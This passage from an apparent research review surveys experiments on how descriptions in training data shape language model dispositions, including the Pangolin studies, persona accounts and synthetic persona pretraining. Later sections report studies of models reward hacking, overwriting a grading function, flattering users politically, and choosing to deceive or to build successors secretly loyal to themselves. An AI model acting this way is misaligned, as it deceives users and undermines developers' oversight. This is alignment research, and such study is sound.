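In the teacher task, the model might merely be associating words. If "Italy" often appears near "female" in the statements, "female" might become more likely after "Italy" even if the model doesn't grasp what the statements mean. Meinke and Evans guarded against this by phrasing half of the statements in terms of the opposite sex ("almost no teachers are men"). They also replaced "male" and "female" in the statements with "men" and "women", and prompted the model with capital cities when the statements had named only countries, and vice versa. The shifts shrank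 but mostly remained statistically significant, and were between 0.22 and 0.35 nats for the 175-billion-parameter model. So the models were responding at least partly to what the statements meant. But when weather reports alternated between sunny and rainy years, statements about particular years had no measurable influence.

When descriptions contradict each other, demonstrations can also determine which one the model follows. Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting accounts of 60 chatbots to two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, and gave the model evidence of how 40 of the chatbots actually behaved. When that evidence always agreed with TechNews, the model gave the TechNews account of the other 20 chatbots 98% of the time. This fell to 92% when the evidence agreed with TechNews three times in four. However, the test only measured whether the model gave the right description,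 and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source were inconclusive.

### Learning to act on instructions

The sample exchanges for other chatbots more than doubled accuracy, which suggests that a model has to learn both how descriptions in general relate to behaviour and what the particular description says. Cook and colleagues designed their training around this separation.

Their main test used 200 short Python functions with made-up names, each of which performs a chain of arithmetic on a whole number. No model could know in advance what "Zibble" does to 7. The training had two stages:

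1. The model trains on the source code of 100 functions together with worked examples of what each returns.
2. The model trains on the source code of the other 100 functions, with no examples.

The researchers then asked for the results of functions from the second stage without showing the code. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, got 37% right. Training on either stage alone left accuracy at or near zero. The failure with the second stage alone is more informative, because the model had trained on a complete and exact account of every function and could still almost never give the right result.

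The reverse order can also work. A model can train on all the source code first and only later see worked examples for half of the functions, which then improves its ability to run the other half. In this later stage, reinforcement learning worked better than imitating worked examples, which the model tended to memorise at first. A description can therefore remain unused in a model until further training makes it usable, so descriptions that have no effect when a base model is tested could still cause harm later.

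Once a model has been through the first stage, it learns very efficiently from descriptions. Training on the source code of one function was as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples of it. The comparison is fair because the model that learned from examples had also gone through the first stage, but it doesn't count the training which that stage required. The model was also less reliable when running a function from memory than when the code was in the prompt. As with the chatbots, the method depended on introducing the code in many different ways.

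Descriptions can also help when the examples are skewed. In another experiment, GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, learned ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. When most of the examples used the same few shifts, the model did worse on other shifts. Training on code for the ciphers avoided this bias, and combining the code with the skewed examples worked best. Something similar may hold for dispositions. If a corpus contains a courtier's letters to the king but none to the bishop, the description "he flatters everyone above him" still covers both.

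Flattery differs from functions and ciphers in ways that could make a description of it easier to act on in one respect and harder in another. It should be easier because a flattering reply takes no calculation and a pretrained model can already write one, whereas a function has a single right answer that takes several steps to compute. It could be harder because source code states exactly what to do, while descriptions of people are nearly always written in plain English, and the models learned less from plain-English versions of the same functions.

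An ordinary corpus may provide some of the first stage by itself. Critics call a letter fawning and then quote it, and novelists introduce a man as a flatterer before he speaks. Such pairs could teach a model how descriptions of character relate to speech. GPT-3 reached 17% without any sample exchanges, which fits this idea, although none of these experiments tested it directly.

### What might happen inside the model

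Meinke and Evans name two possible mechanisms and do not decide between them. The model might recall the description when it answers and act on it without writing it down. Or the inference might happen during training, so that the trained model links the name Pangolin directly to answering in German.

The existing results constrain both ideas but don't show which is right. If models follow a description by recalling it when they answer, they must need more than recall, since small models could state the descriptions and still not follow them. If models draw the conclusions during training, they miss some very easy ones. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not become more likely to name Smith when asked who was mayor of Icardsville in 2014. The model learns the link only from the name to the office. This may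 also be part of why paraphrases help, as some of them will put the name and the behaviour in the order that the test requires.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) makes a more concrete proposal, that finetuning often amounts to adding a steering vector to the model's internal state. At each token, that state consists of long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is a fixed list added to them to push the output in some direction, such as towards caution.

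In one of their tasks, they trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to choose the safe option in a range of scenarios (or always the risky one), without labelling the options. The model afterwards described itself as cautious or risk-seeking accordingly. They had trained only a small add-on, known as a LoRA adapter, and left the original parameters alone, which made it easy to see what had changed. Their case rests on several observations:

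- An adapter on a single layer of the network worked as well as adapters on every layer.
- The adapter added almost the same direction at every token they examined, even in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar.
- Adding that direction by hand, with no adapter, reproduced some of the effect, and a vector trained from scratch did as well as the adapter or better.
- When they translated the safe model's vector into vocabulary, the closest words included "cautious" and "lowering".

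The proposed explanation is that the base model already has an internal representation of caution that many of its behaviours depend on. Training pushes the model towards caution because that helps with the scenarios, and everything else that depends on the representation shifts as well.

All the tasks that Wang and colleagues studied train the model on instances (choices, distances between cities, outputs of functions) and test whether it can report the underlying fact or trait. Pangolin requires the opposite step, from the report to the instances. If the same representation serves both directions, a description might well produce the same push, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

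A constant push also wouldn't suffice for Pangolin, since it would make every chatbot speak German. For tasks with code names, such as "City 12345" for a real city, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, and a push tied to the word "Pangolin" could work the same way. Three other results are reasons for caution. Repeated runs on the same function produced rather different vectors, so training does not settle on one particular direction. In the city and function tasks, single-layer adapters generalised but adapters on every layer mostly failed to, so the mechanism may be simple partly because the researchers used a simple adapter. And in a task where the model was meant to take risks only after a trigger, neither adapters nor vectors taught it to report the trigger, which leaves conditional dispositions unexplained.

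### Descriptions as evidence about a persona

The persona account from Marks and colleagues operates at a higher level and doesn't depend on any one of these mechanisms. A persona is a set of traits, values and style that stays constant across the text of one speaker and that a model can imitate. The characters that a model learns in pretraining are personas in this sense, and later training changes how much weight each of them gets. In symbols, for a text x in a context c:

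P(x | c) = Σ_z P(z | c) · P(x | z, c)

Here z ranges over the possible personas, P(z | c) is the probability that persona z is speaking in context c, and P(x | z, c) is the probability that this persona would produce the text x in that context.

The formula suggests that enacting text mainly teaches P(x | z, c), such as how a flatterer writes, while text that describes a speaker mainly changes P(z | c), such as how likely that speaker is to be a flatterer. For example, "Pangolin answers in German" doesn't teach a model German, but it can raise the probability that a speaker called Pangolin is a German speaker.

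Take a simple case with two personas. One flatters in 80% of its replies and the other in 5%. If the model gives the flatterer a weight of 0.2, the overall rate of flattery is:

0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

Suppose that the model then trains on documents describing the assistant as a flatterer, and the weight rises to 0.5:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425

Flattery more than doubles, from 20% to 42.5%, though neither persona has changed. If the weight had instead stayed at 0.2 and a large batch of letters had raised the flatterer's own rate to 95%, the overall rate would have risen only to 23%. But descriptions have little effect if the model has hardly learned the behaviour. If its "flatterer" had flattered in just 10% of replies, the same descriptions would have moved the overall rate from 6% to 7.5%. This fits the chatbot experiments, which used behaviours that had already appeared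 in GPT-3's pretraining data. Berglund and colleagues point out that new tasks would be a tougher test.

Enacting text can shift the weights too. In Marks and colleagues' version of the account, training the assistant on a reply raises the weight of every persona that would have given that reply. In the example, the flatterer is 16 times as likely as the other persona to produce a flattering reply, so an ideal reasoner who saw one such reply would raise the flatterer's weight from 0.2 to 0.8. (Training on one example has a much smaller effect.) This applies to replies by the assistant, whereas a courtier's letter is evidence about the courtier and should affect the assistant only as far as the model treats the two as the same kind of speaker. The same is true of descriptions of courtiers, and may be true in a different way of reflections in which a speaker describes itself.

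Inference also runs from behaviour to identity. Someone who knows the seven descriptions and reads a few German replies will guess that Pangolin wrote the replies. Imran and colleagues (2025) study this kind of inference in language models. In the formula, the replies become part of the context c and increase Pangolin's share of P(z | c).

Conversely, a sufficiently detailed description can teach a model P(x | z, c). The source code of a made-up function specifies a new behaviour rather than selecting one the model already has, and after suitable training the model could carry it out. A manual of flattery might similarly teach subtler flattery to a model that could produce only crude compliments.

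### How well the persona account fits

Marks and colleagues cite the Pangolin result as support for their view, since a model that learns a fact about a character should use it when playing that character. The result supports them less strongly than their summary implies, because the largest GPT-3 model never answered in German under the standard prompt. Their account also doesn't explain why 300 identical copies of a description did nothing when 300 paraphrases worked, since the paraphrases add almost no new evidence about Pangolin. The identical copies seem to have failed because of how training stores information, which the formula doesn't cover.

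Evidence from inside models is more favourable to the account. Marks and colleagues describe earlier work that found internal features for traits such as sycophancy. These features are active when a model processes pretraining text in which people show the trait, and amplifying them makes the assistant show it too. The model therefore seems to use some of the same features for the assistant as for characters in the pretraining text, as the account requires.

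In the online discussion of the post by Marks and colleagues, one commenter objected that its account could have explained the opposite findings just as easily. One prominent piece of evidence is that models finetuned to write insecure code start to express a wish to harm people, supposedly because malicious characters write such code. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught, so the account would also have seemed successful if the models had stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the training examples look much worse than ordinary carelessness, and pointed to a clearer case in which models trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. The commenter agreed that this case was harder to explain away.

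The objection also applies to the flattery example. The weights of 0.2 and 0.5 are invented, and the account gives no way to calculate real ones. For now, the formula is useful mainly for separating the question of whether a model can produce a behaviour from the question of whom the model attributes that behaviour to.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain. A shorter post on the *persona selection model* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raises the concern that as post-training grows, later models may behave less like any character in the corpus. Descriptions in pretraining data might then matter less, because post-training could override them more easily. But in the German film reviews example, later training turned a few descriptions into a habit, so more post-training won't necessarily weaken their effect.

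## First person and third person: who speaks and who is described

The training documents described Pangolin in the third person, but in the test the model had to answer as Pangolin. A text's grammatical person doesn't determine whether it describes a disposition or enacts it. Flatterers can describe themselves in the first person, and their flattery can appear in other people's stories as well as in their own letters.

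### Four combinations

Invented examples fill all four cells:

| | Describes flattery | Enacts flattery |
|---|---|---|
| First person | "I tend to flatter people I need." | "Sire, I read your verses until the candle failed, and Homer would have burned his own." |
| Third person | "The assistant flatters its users." | The assistant opened the man's poem. "Homer would have envied this," it wrote. |

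The last example is a narrative that contains an enactment. The narrator only reports what the assistant did, but the quoted words are themselves flattery.

Pronouns are a rough guide to these cells. A courtier who writes "Your servant is too dazzled to speak" refers to himself in the third person, and "This ode leaves Homer nothing to do" flatters without any first-person pronoun. Asking whether the speaker is the bearer is more useful. The courtier is the bearer in his letter, whatever pronouns he uses, but the narrator of the story is not. Instructions to AI systems often use the second person ("You are Pangolin, and you answer in German"), which makes the addressee the bearer.

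A model that imitates first-person descriptions such as "I tend to flatter people I need" will produce confessions, which few flatterers make. Speakers also have an interest in how they describe themselves, so their descriptions may be false. For example, someone who says "I'm no flatterer, sire, but Homer would have envied this" enacts the disposition while denying it.

### Kinds of bearer

Whoever speaks, the bearer may be a human, AI systems in general, or the model itself by name:

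- "Courtiers flatter the people they depend on."
- "AI assistants flatter their users."
- "Pangolin flatters its users."

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot called Pangolin on all three sentences. The sentence about courtiers applies to the chatbot only by analogy, if at all. The sentence about AI assistants applies to it as a member of that class, and Tice and colleagues found that documents of this general kind change a model's behaviour. The sentence about Pangolin applies directly, but such text is likely to be scarce. Developers gather most of a pretraining corpus before the model exists, so text in the corpus that uses the name Pangolin is mostly about earlier models in the same family or about the animal. Text about another company's chatbot applies more directly than text about AI assistants in general, but less directly than text about Pangolin.

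### The linking problem

When a user shows Pangolin a poem, the chatbot answers as "I", and the conversation may contain neither the word "Pangolin" nor the word "assistant". The sentence "Pangolin flatters its users" in a document can affect the answer only if the model connects the speaker of the reply with the chatbot in the document. In the persona formula, the document changes the model's predictions about a speaker called Pangolin, and the link determines how far the model treats the speaker of the reply as Pangolin.

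The link should be easier to make if the prompt states the name, or if post-training has taught the model to give its name when asked. It should also be easier if documents use the chat format's word for the model's turns, or describe conversations that look like real ones. It should be harder if many other people or things share the name, or if the corpus ascribes contradictory traits to the same assistant. Berglund and colleagues' chatbots mostly stopped behaving as described when the prompt gave only a roundabout phrase such as "Latent's AI assistant", but the rest is conjecture.

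First-person text has the same problem. "I" refers to millions of different writers in a corpus, and a model could not predict them well if it treated them all as one person. A courtier's letter therefore also needs a link from the courtier to whoever is speaking in the reply.

### The same sentences from different speakers

One way to study the link is to keep the sentences the same and change who says them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, did this with six beliefs about the self from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the positive counterpart of each. For each belief, a language model wrote about 340 brief reactions to everyday events. Someone who believes he is incapable might miss a bus and think, "Of course I got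 the time wrong" (an invented example). The reactions hardly ever named the belief, so nearly all of them are enacting text.

The researchers finetuned post-trained models on the reactions and then gave them a questionnaire. Each question described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. The reply with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. The table shows how many percentage points the trained belief's share of choices rose, from an average of one in six, on types of question that the training had not covered, such as how the respondent explains an event.

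| Presentation of the same sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies in a conversation | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts ("Sam thought: ...") | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Sam's thoughts, which enact the disposition within a third-person text, had 75% to 81% of the effect of the model's own replies. The thought record had less effect than Sam's thoughts, even though it was in the first person and belonged to the model. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the replies' advantage to the model producing them as its own, not to grammatical person. Part of the advantage may come from format, because the questionnaire also had the model reply to a user in a conversation.

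Another comparison avoids some of this difficulty. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their answers about Sam more than their answers about themselves, and models trained on their own replies did the opposite. The effect of training therefore depended partly on whose thoughts the models were trained on. But this interaction was only 2.3 to 3.8 points, and answers about Jordan, a person who never appeared in training, changed nearly as much as the others. Training on Sam's thoughts that he is useless made the models more likely to attribute such thoughts to everyone, including themselves.

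This result suggests that third-person text can carry over to the speaker of a reply, but it probably overstates how easily a disposition spreads from one person to another in pretraining. A few hundred examples that all express one belief give a model little reason to distinguish Sam from other people, whereas a real corpus would also include many people who think well of themselves.

The effects extended beyond the questionnaire to factual questions, which the training had not included. Among models trained on their own replies, the "incapable" versions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" versions on questions that both could answer correctly. Without that option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly, so enacted self-doubt changed how the models used knowledge they still had.

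*CLASH* (2025), a test of how models judge high-stakes dilemmas from several perspectives, compared prompts that asked questions in the first and third person. Models performed worse in the first person, and in most settings they were easier to steer towards a given value in the third person. These results concern how a trained model handles a question, so they have little bearing on what a model learns from a document.

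### Synthetic Persona Pretraining

Wu and colleagues used models that already had a fixed place in a conversation for their own words. A pretraining corpus has no such place unless someone adds one. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added one in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by inserting comments from the same invented speaker into ordinary documents throughout the corpus.

They first wrote a constitution, a statement of values with 35 articles on subjects such as privacy, honesty and the abuse of power. A language model then read a document up to a random point and wrote a short first-person reflection on what it had read in light of the constitution, citing any relevant articles by number. A reflection on the courtier's letter might read: "I don't trust this praise of the king's verses. It plays on his vanity and tells him nothing true." It would cite article 3.4, on manipulation.

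A special marker for the assistant came before each reflection. The model trained on the document and the reflection but not on the marker, and the researchers prevented the rest of the document from drawing on the reflection. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and appeared in 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total, but made up 0.55% of the training tokens.

About half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and the other half from a random sample of harmless ones. The classifier raised many false alarms, and when a stronger model rechecked a sample from its most severe category, it classified 61% of the documents as benign. The instructions for harmless text were to write one very short sentence saying that nothing was at stake, so a large share of the reflections must be such brief notes.

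The main experiment trained five models with 3 billion parameters on the same 500 billion tokens of text:

- The plain model had no reflections.
- The filtered model had none either, and did not learn from the flagged documents.
- The early model had reflections throughout pretraining.
- The late model had the same reflections, but only in midtraining.
- The combined model had them at both stages.

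All five then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations. The language model that had written the reflections also wrote the answers in these conversations and included similar first-person reflections. The researchers also ran a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

Two of the tests concern values. ConstitutionEval has 678 scenarios, each with four possible actions, only one of which complies with the constitution, so guessing scores 25%. The other test presents dilemmas in which an AI system must decide, for example, whether to hide fabricated results in a drug trial so that patients can keep a drug that saves lives. Its score is the share of dilemmas in which the model picks a risky action, such as a deceptive one. The table compares the early and plain models after post-training.

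| Measure | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ConstitutionEval, early model | 37% | 66.7% |
| ConstitutionEval, plain model | 26% | 55.2% |
| Early model's advantage on the hardest scenarios | about 6 points | about 18 points |
| Early model's reduction in risky choices | 2.2 points | 18.2 points |

The growth with scale is striking, but only two sizes were tested, and the larger models also had five times as much data. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between test items but not between training runs. The early model also did not improve on every kind of risk. One important exception was dilemmas about resisting correction by humans, where the plain model made the fewest risky choices.

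The effect of timing varied by test. In the AI dilemmas, the late model did not improve on the plain one, and the early model beat it by about 19 points. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, all three models with reflections did better than the other two, and late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. The jailbreak results fit Tice and colleagues' earlier finding that the latest insertion shifted base models most, but the dilemma results do not, so there may be no single best time to insert such text.

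### Persona binding

The reflections seemed to do very little until post-training. At the end of pretraining, the early model scored 52.1% on ConstitutionEval and the plain model 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap grew to 11.5 points after post-training. In the AI dilemmas, it grew from 2.8 points to 18.2. (The tests used different prompts before and after, so only the gaps are comparable.)

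Minder and colleagues attribute this to "persona binding", in which post-training connects the assistant to the persona that the reflections installed. This is their answer to the linking problem. They tested what the binding depends on by replacing parts of the post-training.

In one version, the researchers kept the users' prompts but used the original answers from public datasets, which did not sound like the reflections. The early model's advantage in the AI dilemmas appeared only with the matching answers, while its advantages on ConstitutionEval and jailbreaks depended much less on the match. The researchers also opened the assistant's turns with either the marker from pretraining or an ordinary label, but this choice had only a small effect. A shared label was apparently a much weaker link than a shared way of talking, which makes it less likely that the word "assistant" in a document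 will be enough.

The researchers also tested whether particular values carried over from the reflections to the model's answers to users. They removed every post-training example that cited a given article, then asked questions that would normally call for it. The plain model never cited the missing article. The early model cited it at 21% of its usual rate on average, and at least occasionally for four of the five articles tested. It could only have learned those citations from the reflections in its pretraining data.

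Practice with a writing style could also explain the results. The same language model wrote the reflections and the post-training answers, so the early model had already practised that style on 51 million examples and perhaps just learned more from another 300,000. The missing articles show that specific content carried over from one stage to the other, but they don't show that the model had formed a persona with stable values, since a habit of citing articles in certain contexts would produce the same result.

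Later changes could undo some of the benefits. All the models became vulnerable to jailbreaks when the researchers removed an internal direction associated with refusal or replaced the chat format with a plain transcript. The early and combined models still scored better than the others on the tests of values. Further training on chemistry texts weakened the values of every model, but mixing in a small number of the original safety examples largely restored them.

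### Reflections without "I"

Minder and colleagues varied grammatical person in experiments with the smaller model. They had the generator write two versions of each reflection, with the same substance and citations. The third-person version never used "I" and had to open with a specific detail of the document. For the courtier's letter, it might read, "The praise of the king's verses plays on his vanity and tells him nothing true."

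The model trained on third-person reflections scored close to the plain model on ConstitutionEval and was slightly more robust to jailbreaks. Replacing the reflections with summaries of the documents gave similar results. At this size, the plain model scored 26% and the model with first-person reflections scored 37%, so removing "I" seems to have eliminated most of the 11-point gain. With 678 scenarios, each model's sampling error is about ±3.5 points, so the choice of test items is unlikely to explain a difference of this size. The AI dilemmas are uninformative here because even first-person reflections barely improved results on them at this scale.

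Third-person text may still work despite these results. All the models apparently received the same first-person post-training, so the model with third-person reflections had to learn a voice that its pretraining persona had never used. It may have learned from the reflections but failed to connect what it learned to the new voice, and that could produce the same results as reflections that had no effect. This mismatch is probably not the whole explanation, since in the larger models the advantage on ConstitutionEval depended much less on matching post-training than the advantage in the AI dilemmas did.

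The rewriting also removed any mention of someone who holds the attitude. "I don't trust this praise" attributes distrust to a speaker, while "The praise plays on his vanity" is a comment that isn't attributed to anyone in particular. "The assistant doesn't trust this praise" would have been a closer equivalent because it changes only the grammatical person. Without that version, the experiment can't separate the effect of grammatical person from the effect of attributing the attitude to someone at all.

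This may be why the result differs so much from that of Wu and colleagues, whose third-person presentation kept most of its effect. They changed only the speaker, so the thoughts still belonged to someone, Sam. Minder and colleagues changed the sentences themselves but kept the assistant's marker. Neither experiment varies only person.

### Does a reflection enact values?

Minder and colleagues claim an advantage over earlier ways of shaping a model's values in pretraining, such as filtering out harmful text or adding documents about good behaviour. They write that under those methods the desired assistant behaviour is "never explicitly demonstrated in pretraining". In effect, they are saying that earlier methods at best described the behaviour, while reflections enact it.

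The reflection on the courtier's letter does pass the enactment test for one disposition. Anyone who wrote it in earnest would be disapproving of manipulation, even though it doesn't describe its speaker as someone who disapproves. "I care about honesty", by contrast, would be a first-person description. The notes on harmless documents also contribute, because a speaker who objected to everything would have a different disposition. When the researchers kept only the reflections on harmful documents, or only those on harmless ones, ConstitutionEval scores and robustness to jailbreaks both fell.

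But disapproving of manipulation is a different disposition from refraining from it. The speaker of a reflection has no user to mislead and nothing to gain. A critic can sincerely condemn flattery in print and still flatter his editor. The reflections demonstrate moral judgement, but most of the behaviour that developers want from an assistant, such as giving an honest opinion of a bad poem, first appears in the post-training conversations.

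The claim about earlier methods is also too broad. Minder and colleagues themselves note that the pretraining data for SafeLM, an earlier model, included refusals, and a refusal of a harmful request demonstrates assistant behaviour. SafeLM resisted jailbreaks better than the small models with reflections, but it refused 33.2% of benign requests and had the lowest ConstitutionEval score in the comparison. It also trained on ten times as many tokens and had different post-training, so the comparison can't show that refusals are worse training text than reflections.

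The tests of values mostly measure judgement as well. ConstitutionEval is about which course of action is best, and the AI dilemmas are about which action the model would take. In both, the answer is read from the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options. Models trained on moral judgements might do well on such questions without behaving better in a real task. In the jailbreak tests, the models had to write responses, and including reflections from the start of pretraining had no advantage over adding them at the end.

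## Experiments with documents that describe how AI systems behave

Those reflections were written in an AI assistant's own voice, but hardly any text in an ordinary corpus is. Much more of it describes AI systems from the outside. News reports, safety research and science fiction often portray them as deceptive or dangerous, and a model that later answers as an AI assistant may treat such text as evidence of how AI assistants behave. Tice and colleagues call this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment", a name they take from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. Misalignment here means conduct that goes against what developers and users want, such as deceiving them or resisting their control.

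The experiments on Pangolin and the other invented chatbots used harmless quirks. Later researchers used behavior that worries developers, and attributed it to AI systems in general or to the model's own family.

### Documents about reward hacking

Hu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. One describes a fictional Claude that hacks its rewards whenever it can, and the other a fictional Claude that never does. Behind each set is a list of facts, four of which come in opposite pairs:

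| Subject | Hacking set | No-hacking set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's main aim | To maximize its reward | To do what the user intends |
| Claude's conduct | Always hacks when it has the chance | Never hacks |
| Anthropic's training environments | Open to hacking | Completely secure |
| Most efficient way to maximize reward | Hacking | Following the user's intent |

Only the first two rows ascribe a disposition to Claude. The others describe its training and what that training rewards. The hacking set also had three extra facts linking the pursuit of reward to hacking, which made it the larger set. Terms such as "reward hacking" were about equally common in both sets, so a difference between the resulting models should come from the documents' claims rather than how often the subject appears.

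Hu and colleagues finetuned base models of several sizes from an internal Anthropic series, and a separate base model called Haiku. They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat. For instance, a model asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone could exaggerate and skip the phone's known faults. In the prompt, they showed the model a few sample exchanges, all free of hacking, and told it that its scratchpad, where it reasons before answering, was hidden from oversight. Another language model judged whether each response met the task's criterion for hacking, and whether the scratchpad contained reasoning about how to maximize reward.

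| Measure | Before finetuning | After the hacking set | After the no-hacking set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

In the XL model, the hacking set nearly doubled the rate of hacking and the no-hacking set cut it by about a quarter. Neither set contained examples of hacking for the models to copy.

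The rates of hacking were low, though, and the criteria were loose. One criterion counted pretentious language in a description of an abstract painting, which an honest model might also produce. The hacking set did not increase hacking in the L model, for reasons Hu and colleagues could not identify, and the no-hacking set did not reduce it in the S model, which went off task in 10% to 15% of its responses. Reasoning about reward is clearer evidence, because it hardly occurred before finetuning and the hacking set raised it in every model, most of all in the larger ones. But such reasoning is also closer to the wording of the documents than hacking is. In the S model, some of what the judge counted as reasoning was facts recited from the training documents.

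Hu and colleagues next trained the Haiku models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of an answer. This made them usable on a wider range of tests without teaching them much about how to behave. One test measured political sycophancy, the tendency to express the political opinions a user seems to hold. For example, a user might say he is a 37-year-old liberal politician and ask whether corporations make too much profit. The hacking set made the model more likely to give the answer that suited the user, and the no-hacking set made it less likely. Neither set was based on facts about flattery, although the documents may well have used it as an example of hacking.

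In another test, the model could pass a programming exercise by overwriting the function that graded it. It tried this in 0.09% of cases after training on the hacking set, 0.01% after training on the no-hacking set, and 0.02% without training on either set. Only the model trained on the hacking set succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. Events this rare give unreliable statistics, but the direction of the differences agrees with the other results.

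### What a denial teaches

The no-hacking set lowered hacking in the XL model but unintentionally raised reasoning about reward from 0.5% to 2.2%. Hu and colleagues checked the transcripts and concluded that the increase was real. They attribute it to some of the set's documents, which discuss maximizing reward to support the claim that following the user's intent is the best way to do it.

An invented sentence about a courtier has the same structure: "The chancellor never flatters the king, because he has found that candour earns more favour." It denies that the chancellor flatters but suggests that he wants favour. A model that learned both points would portray him as flattering less and thinking about favour more. Similarly, the XL model hacked less, as the documents stated, but also picked up a motive they gave to explain why Claude doesn't hack. This result therefore does not show that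 models overlook the word "never". Whether a passage affirms or denies a disposition has to be recorded separately for each disposition, since one passage can deny hacking and ascribe an interest in reward.

The experiment also can't show how well a denial works on its own. Its documents always paired the claim that Claude never hacks with the claim that it does what the user intends, and a model could become less inclined to hack by learning only the second claim. Documents that denied hacking without describing an alternative would be a better test.

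Informal evidence suggests that bare denials work poorly. A forum user, gabeorosan, reported in 2026 on finetuning tests inspired by a paper on "negation neglect". The training documents contained false claims, and each came with some kind of warning. When the warning simply said that the document was false, the model still mostly came to believe the claims. Belief fell significantly when the warning attributed the document to a known fiction writer or cited a credible expert who called the claims false, even though the warnings were about the same length. The suggested explanation is that models had seen similar framings in earlier training and had learned how to interpret them. These tests deserve little weight on their own because one person ran them and they concern facts rather than dispositions. They are consistent with the experiment on Claude, in which the denial ran through whole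 documents that looked like ordinary articles.

### What later training removed

Hu and colleagues also put the Haiku models through more realistic post-training. Some models learned to imitate sample conversations with an assistant (supervised finetuning), and others went through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Either kind of training removed the worst effects of the hacking set, which were increases in deceptive behaviour and in attempts to overwrite the grading function. After one version of reinforcement learning, deceptive reasoning was still slightly elevated, at 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

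Milder effects lasted longer. Models trained on the hacking set still hacked slightly more after every kind of post-training, though some of these differences may be noise. The reduction in hacking from the no-hacking set persisted after reinforcement learning but not after supervised finetuning. For sycophancy, supervised finetuning on Anthropic's production data left no significant difference between the models. After the other kinds of post-training, at least one of the two sets still had some effect on sycophancy, but in no clear pattern.

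The effects of the documents generally survived reinforcement learning better than supervised finetuning. Hu and colleagues think this is because supervised finetuning trains a model on answers it did not produce, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers, which already reflect what it learned from the documents. Developers usually apply both in sequence, which would probably remove more of the effect than either did alone.

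Another experiment suggests that a description's effect can seem to disappear but still influence later training. After supervised finetuning for helpfulness alone, all the models showed very little reasoning about reward. Hu and colleagues then trained them in a toy environment where the grader accepted hacks as well as proper solutions. Every model learned to hack more, but those trained on the hacking set before the finetuning reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. Similarly, in the experiment with German film reviews, reinforcement learning turned a description's faint effect into a strong habit.

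Hu and colleagues present all of this as preliminary. Training on the documents also somewhat reduced the general performance of the models, which wrote fewer correct Python functions and ended reinforcement learning with lower scores.

### A corpus with one per cent more text about AI

The final stage of training used only those documents. Tice and colleagues came closer to natural conditions by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on ordinary data and another on data from which they had removed most text about AI. Two more models had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

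Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 scenarios to test the models, each requiring an AI system to choose between two actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. In every scenario, the bad option would help an AI achieve almost any goal of its own. Claude based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 on a textbook.

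Tice and colleagues generated the synthetic documents from the article scenarios, roughly 2,800 per scenario for each of the two choices. The documents took forms such as research papers, news stories, lectures and film summaries. The researchers generated none for the textbook scenarios, so that they could use those scenarios to test whether the effect extends to situations that the documents don't cover.

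The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column is for the same models after identical post-training, with no instruction about what kind of assistant to be.

| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Bad AI conduct, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
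| Bad AI conduct, midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
| Bad AI conduct, final 1% only | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Good AI conduct, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Good AI conduct, midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Good AI conduct, final 1% only | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

The baseline of 44.7% is hard to interpret because it is close to chance. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The model trained on ordinary data had the strongest tendency to choose by position. Its score may reflect confusion as much as a bad view of AI systems, and part of its difference from the filtered model may have the same cause. Scores of 73.5% and 0.9% can't come from picking by position, so they are much better evidence that the documents changed what the models expect an AI to do.

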